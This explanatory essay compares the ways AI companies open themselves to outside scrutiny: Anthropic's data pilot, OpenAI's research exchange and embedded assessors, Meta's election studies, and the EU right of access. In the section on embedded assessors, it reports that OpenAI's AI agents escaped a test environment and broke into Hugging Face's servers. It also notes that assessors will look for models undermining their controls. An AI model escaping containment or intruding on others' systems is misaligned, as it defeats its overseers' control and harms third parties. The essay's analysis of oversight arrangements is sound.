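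Of the grounds for objecting to outside research, accuracy is the one a company could most easily abuse. Suppose the Oxford group had concluded that Claude flatters one user in ten. Anthropic could have objected, with some justification, that its tool exaggerates such problems. The tool's instructions encourage Claude to describe harmful behaviour clearly, so ordinary legal guidance may end up in a category called "uncredentialed legal advice". The tool's published accuracy figures also come from tests on conversation topics, and nobody had validated its judgements of Claude's behaviour or users' emotions. Anthropic therefore advises researchers not to use these categories to estimate how common a harm is. The advice is sound, but it rules out a kind of finding that critics would particularly want. Anthropic says the corrections it requested in the pilot concerned descriptions of how the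 tool works.

Anthropic edited or removed a small share of the categories and dropped one whole question from Oxford's results, because it strongly suspected that the question's poor wording had produced misleading categories. It may well have been right, but the Oxford researchers could not read the conversations to check. Anthropic's Societal Impacts team had the final say on what to share, which is better than leaving the decision to the policy staff, though the team still works for Anthropic.

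Like the companies' own early studies, the pilot left out all business customers.

The early results would have given Anthropic little reason to object. Stanford's researchers found that in more than half of the conversations, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves. METR's preliminary finding was also good news for the company: newer models save programmers more time than older ones.

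METR's estimate depends on Claude's guesses of how long each task would have taken without AI. To check them, METR compared such guesses with known completion times from an earlier study and found that the two were correlated. But guesses can be correlated with the true times and still be too high. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes without AI and 40 with it, a saving of 20 minutes. If Claude always guessed twice the true time without AI, the correlation would be perfect, but the apparent saving on this task would be 80 minutes.

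Anthropic chose groups it already knew and trusted, which makes sense for a trial that was likely to have problems. Accepting a capable critic with no previous ties to the company would be a fairer test of its openness. It is now inviting other researchers to register their interest, though it has not decided how many studies it can support. It has also published the exact results the three groups received, so anyone can check the groups' conclusions against the categories, but not whether the categories accurately reflect the chats.

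### OpenAI's Economic Research Exchange

OpenAI supports outside economists through its Economic Research Exchange. The first cohort has 19 researchers from universities in the United States, Europe and Japan. OpenAI describes their work as "independent inquiry" and says they pursue original projects with support from its Economic Research team. The researchers may devise their own questions, but OpenAI selects who participates. OpenAI does not specify in its list of participants whether they can use ChatGPT data or whether the company may review their papers.

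One participant in the Exchange is Anders Humlum of the University of Chicago, whose earlier study with Emilie Vestergaard used Danish employment records and did not need OpenAI's data. His joining does not cast doubt on that study, but it leaves fewer labour economists with no connection to OpenAI. The company also has three professors working part-time as economists in residence and three doctoral students as visiting researchers.

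### What happened when Meta let academics in

The best-known precedent is a set of studies of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. The political scientists Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker led a team of outside academics who worked with Meta's researchers. The academics took no pay from Meta and registered their plans before analysing the data. Meta agreed not to block a paper because of its findings. These are strong protections, and Anthropic's pilot has several similar ones.

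The project also had an independent observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In *Independence by permission* (2023), published in Science with the first results, Wagner judged the research rigorous and ethical but did not think it should be a model for future work between companies and academics. Unlike Meta's staff, the academics did not know how the company's data and software worked, so Meta could influence the project through practical decisions about the workflow, including which studies came first. Outsiders also can't ask for records they don't know exist.

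A dispute over one of the studies illustrates the problem. Researchers gave some Facebook users a chronological feed for three months around the election and compared them with users who kept the usual ranking. They found no significant effect on political polarisation, but people with the chronological feed saw more content from untrustworthy sources, which made the usual ranking look useful against misinformation.

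In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in Science that Meta had made temporary emergency changes to its ranking after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. They estimated that the changes cut the share of misinformation in users' news feeds by about a quarter. The comparison group therefore saw less misinformation than Facebook users normally did, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the ordinary ranking also curbs misinformation.

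Meta had publicly announced some of the emergency measures in 2020, and the original finding could be correct for the weeks it covered. But even though the academics had good contracts and a careful design, readers could still draw the wrong conclusion because the company was changing the product during the experiment.

AI companies change their models often, so outside studies of chatbots could easily have the same problem. Researchers who didn't know about a change might attribute its effects to the users. Anthropic handled this well in METR's case by choosing a period that included the release of a new model, so that METR could compare usage before and after.

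### A legal right to data

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, researchers can request some data whether or not the company is willing. A national regulator vets the researchers, who must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and make their results freely available. If the regulator approves the project, the company must provide the data. The company can ask for changes to the request if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets, but the regulator decides, and the company has no right to approve the paper.

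This right to non-public data took practical effect in October 2025, when the detailed rules came into force. The law also gives researchers access to data that are already public on a platform. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to public data.

The law covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the Commission has designated. It has no separate category for chatbots, so the right applies to a chatbot only if the Commission has designated it or a service it is part of. ChatGPT's search feature is large enough to qualify, since OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly users of it in the EU for the six months to September 2025. A designation that covered only search might still exclude many of the conversations that impact researchers want, such as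 one in which someone asks for advice about a divorce without searching the web. The right is easier to apply to Grok where it is part of X, which the Commission designated in 2023.

Researchers can request non-public data only to study "systemic risks" in the EU or what the company does about them. The law's list includes harm to elections, fundamental rights, children, and physical and mental well-being. A study of whether long chats make teenagers lonelier would easily qualify, but a study of whether companies that buy ChatGPT hire fewer graduates probably would not. This route is therefore much more promising for research on users than for research on jobs.

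Even with a legal right of access, outsiders would not know what to ask for without a list of the records a company keeps and the changes it has made to its product. The academics in Meta's project lacked such a list.

### Money for outside research

In June 2026 Anthropic committed an initial $200 million to research on how AI affects jobs and the economy. ABC News' *Anthropic pledges $200M to research AI's economic impact* (2026) reports that the money will go to an Economic Futures Research Fund, which will pay for research trials and for evaluations of public policies the company considers promising. At the time, Anthropic did not say who would choose the projects, how long the money had to last, or whether grantees could publish without its approval.

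The $200 million is a very large amount for this field, enough to cover more than 12 years of the Health Effects Institute's spending. In 2025 Anthropic had started a much smaller programme, with grants of $10,000 to $50,000 and $5,000 in credits for using Claude, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). $200 million would pay for 4,000 grants of $50,000.

The fund's purpose limits the questions that researchers can use its money to study, even if Anthropic never comments on a draft. Governments need to know whether a wage subsidy or retraining course works, but evaluating one will not usually show whether people lost their jobs because of Claude. If most of the field's money went to such evaluations, the result could be what Bak-Coleman and colleagues call industrial distraction.

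The length of a grant also matters. The 2025 programme was for studies that economists could finish in under six months, which favours short experiments and existing data over studies that follow trainees for several years. Over time, such grants could cause industrial selection, a danger that the philosophers Cailin O'Connor and James Weatherall also describe in *The Misinformation Age* (2019).

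Anthropic could reduce the danger by giving the money to an independent body that sets its own priorities, as vehicle makers did with the Health Effects Institute. It could also reserve part of the fund for studies lasting at least five years. If it has already done either, it could answer much of this objection by publishing the fund's rules.

### Ties that readers don't see

Readers can allow for a company's influence only if they know about it. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026), Bak-Coleman and co-authors examined 295 papers on social media from leading journals. About half had industry ties that their authors should have disclosed, such as earlier funding, joint work or a job at a company, but most of those ties were not disclosed in the papers. The researchers also found undisclosed ties among the journals' editors and reviewers.

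A fairly small group of academics with long-standing relationships with companies accounted for much of the pattern. Papers with industry ties also got more attention from other academics, policymakers and the news media, and were less likely to examine the effects of a platform's own large-scale features.

This doesn't show that companies steered anyone. An academic who already wants to study users' behaviour may find it easier to get a company's help than one who wants to study its ranking system, and a researcher may fail to disclose an old grant out of carelessness. Whatever the reason, a reader who compares a company's study with three academic papers may think that three independent teams have confirmed it, when two of those teams have worked with the company.

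The AI companies could help by publishing the amount and conditions of each grant. OpenAI has made a start by naming everyone in its Exchange, so a journal editor can check whether an author has declared the connection.

### Assessors inside OpenAI

The newest approach is to bring outsiders, called embedded assessors, into the company. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. That September Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as an employee, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

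On 16 November OpenAI announced its first agreements, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. All four will study technical safety. Apollo Research, for example, will look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. None will study jobs or other social effects, but the agreements' terms are the most detailed available on how an AI company treats outsiders who work on its premises.

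#### Access

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will have access to a handful of OpenAI's models for six weeks from early December, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Its staff can read the models' raw reasoning and some of OpenAI's private tests. They can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce promises in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* to report which requests OpenAI refuses and how the refusals affect its conclusions. It also says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

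Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work within OpenAI for four months. METR's first assessment covers a single training run, OpenAI's largest of its kind, but METR may set its own priorities within that run. The main readers of Goodfire's work will be OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that this makes it look much like contract work.

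Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that if an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, the assessors must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list.

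#### Publication

Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI sees the report before publication and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo Research will publish two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information from them, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

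Apollo Research cannot publish anything based on what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the assessors establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, but they might not know what it was.

OpenAI had also asked in September for time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This is normal for a security flaw, because publishing it at once could help criminals.

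#### Disputes and conflicts of interest

If Transluce and OpenAI disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or go directly to the committee. The committee will receive the full, unredacted report. OpenAI's economists are not known to have a similar route to the board.

Transluce is taking no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment and desks. Transluce can send only people whom OpenAI approves, and OpenAI may screen them for conflicts of interest as well as security. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also lists "cool off periods" among its protocols, presumably to discourage assessors from moving straight into jobs at the company.

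Assessors have an interest in being invited back. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but have not settled the details. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. The refusal suggests Goodfire values its independence, but a company that OpenAI might buy still has more to gain from pleasing OpenAI than a charity does.

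### Three dismissals

Outside assessors learn a lot from a company's employees. Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Mikita Balesni had also worked on that investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

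OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it has not published the details. It also said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

The three published a letter on 8 October denying that they had leaked to the press or done anything wrong in their dealings with METR. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, also reports the reasons two of them say they were given. Korbak said OpenAI told him, only orally, that it had dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She said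 OpenAI had given her access to the email for recruiting, and IT staff had not removed the access when she asked. Balesni believed that OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have good evidence that it cannot publish without exposing confidential information or inviting a lawsuit. The three may have followed the rules as they understood them. If OpenAI dismissed them because of contact with METR, that would be a serious reason to doubt the company's promises to assessors. Only Korbak's account directly supports that explanation, and OpenAI did not connect the dismissals with METR when it spoke to Fortune.

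The dismissals could discourage other employees even if OpenAI was right. An employee who has heard Korbak's account but not OpenAI's evidence may decide to tell assessors as little as possible. According to the letter, colleagues were already afraid to speak. OpenAI could reassure its staff by publishing a clear rule on what they may tell an assessor and letting someone outside management hear appeals.

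The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to restrict auditors' access. OpenAI has not ended that work, and METR was among the four groups chosen in November. The assessors have less access than Altman promised, but that doesn't show that the dismissals were the reason.

### Could embedded assessors check research on jobs?

The three approaches, sharing data, paying for research and admitting assessors, leave the company with different amounts of control.

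| Arrangement | Who picks the question | Who holds the data | Who can stop publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot | The outside group, once Anthropic has chosen it | Anthropic | Anthropic can object on four grounds, but not because a finding is inconvenient |
| OpenAI's Exchange | The researchers, whom OpenAI selects | Unclear | Unclear |
| Meta's election studies | The academics together with Meta | Meta | Meta could not block a paper because of its findings |
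| EU right of access | The researchers, if a regulator approves | The company, which must share it | Not the company |
| Anthropic's research fund | Anthropic sets the broad subject | Depends on the study | Unclear |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | OpenAI and the assessor agree on it | OpenAI | OpenAI can have evidence removed, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal models |

Unlike everyone else in the table, embedded assessors could see the research that a company did not publish. An economist working inside OpenAI or Anthropic could compare abandoned drafts with published papers and count how many of each had unwelcome results, without having to repeat the company's studies. Six weeks might be enough for this comparison, though it would be far too short to measure AI's effect on anyone's career.

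Some restrictions on safety assessors would matter less in economic research. The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious limit for Transluce, but most economic effects come from models that people can already use. Apollo Research proposes that assessors test specific claims by the developer, which would suit economics well. For example, an assessor with access to the underlying data could examine how OpenAI estimated the time that AI saves workers.

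Other restrictions would matter more. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove non-public information, and nearly all usage data is non-public. If OpenAI applied that rule broadly to an economist's work, the economist could publish conclusions but not the numbers behind them. An agreement for impact research would need to define confidential information narrowly, for example as users' identities, customers' names and unreleased products, and let researchers publish totals and averages by default.

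The rule on conversations with employees would also be a bigger obstacle. A safety assessor can often confirm an employee's remark by testing the model. But if a company economist says a manager discouraged a study of layoffs, there may be no document to confirm it. Under Apollo Research's terms, the assessor could then publish the remark only if the company vouched for it.

Giving a company time to fix a problem before publication makes little sense for most economic findings, because a company cannot reverse a fall in graduate hiring the way it can repair a security flaw. Limiting the delay to a fixed period of perhaps 30 days would give the company time to correct mistakes and prepare a reply.

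Finding suitable assessors could also be difficult. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce specialise in AI models, and of the three, only METR has done much work on productivity. Universities could lend economists for a few months, but many of the best qualified already have ties to an AI company, and some may hope for another grant from it. Government statisticians might be a better choice because they are used to working with confidential records and could compare their findings with employment data that the company does not have.

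Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. An assessor of economic research would depend less on the company's attention, because governments, unions and investors could act on a published count of the studies the company had suppressed. For that purpose, the right to publish the count matters more than working inside the company.
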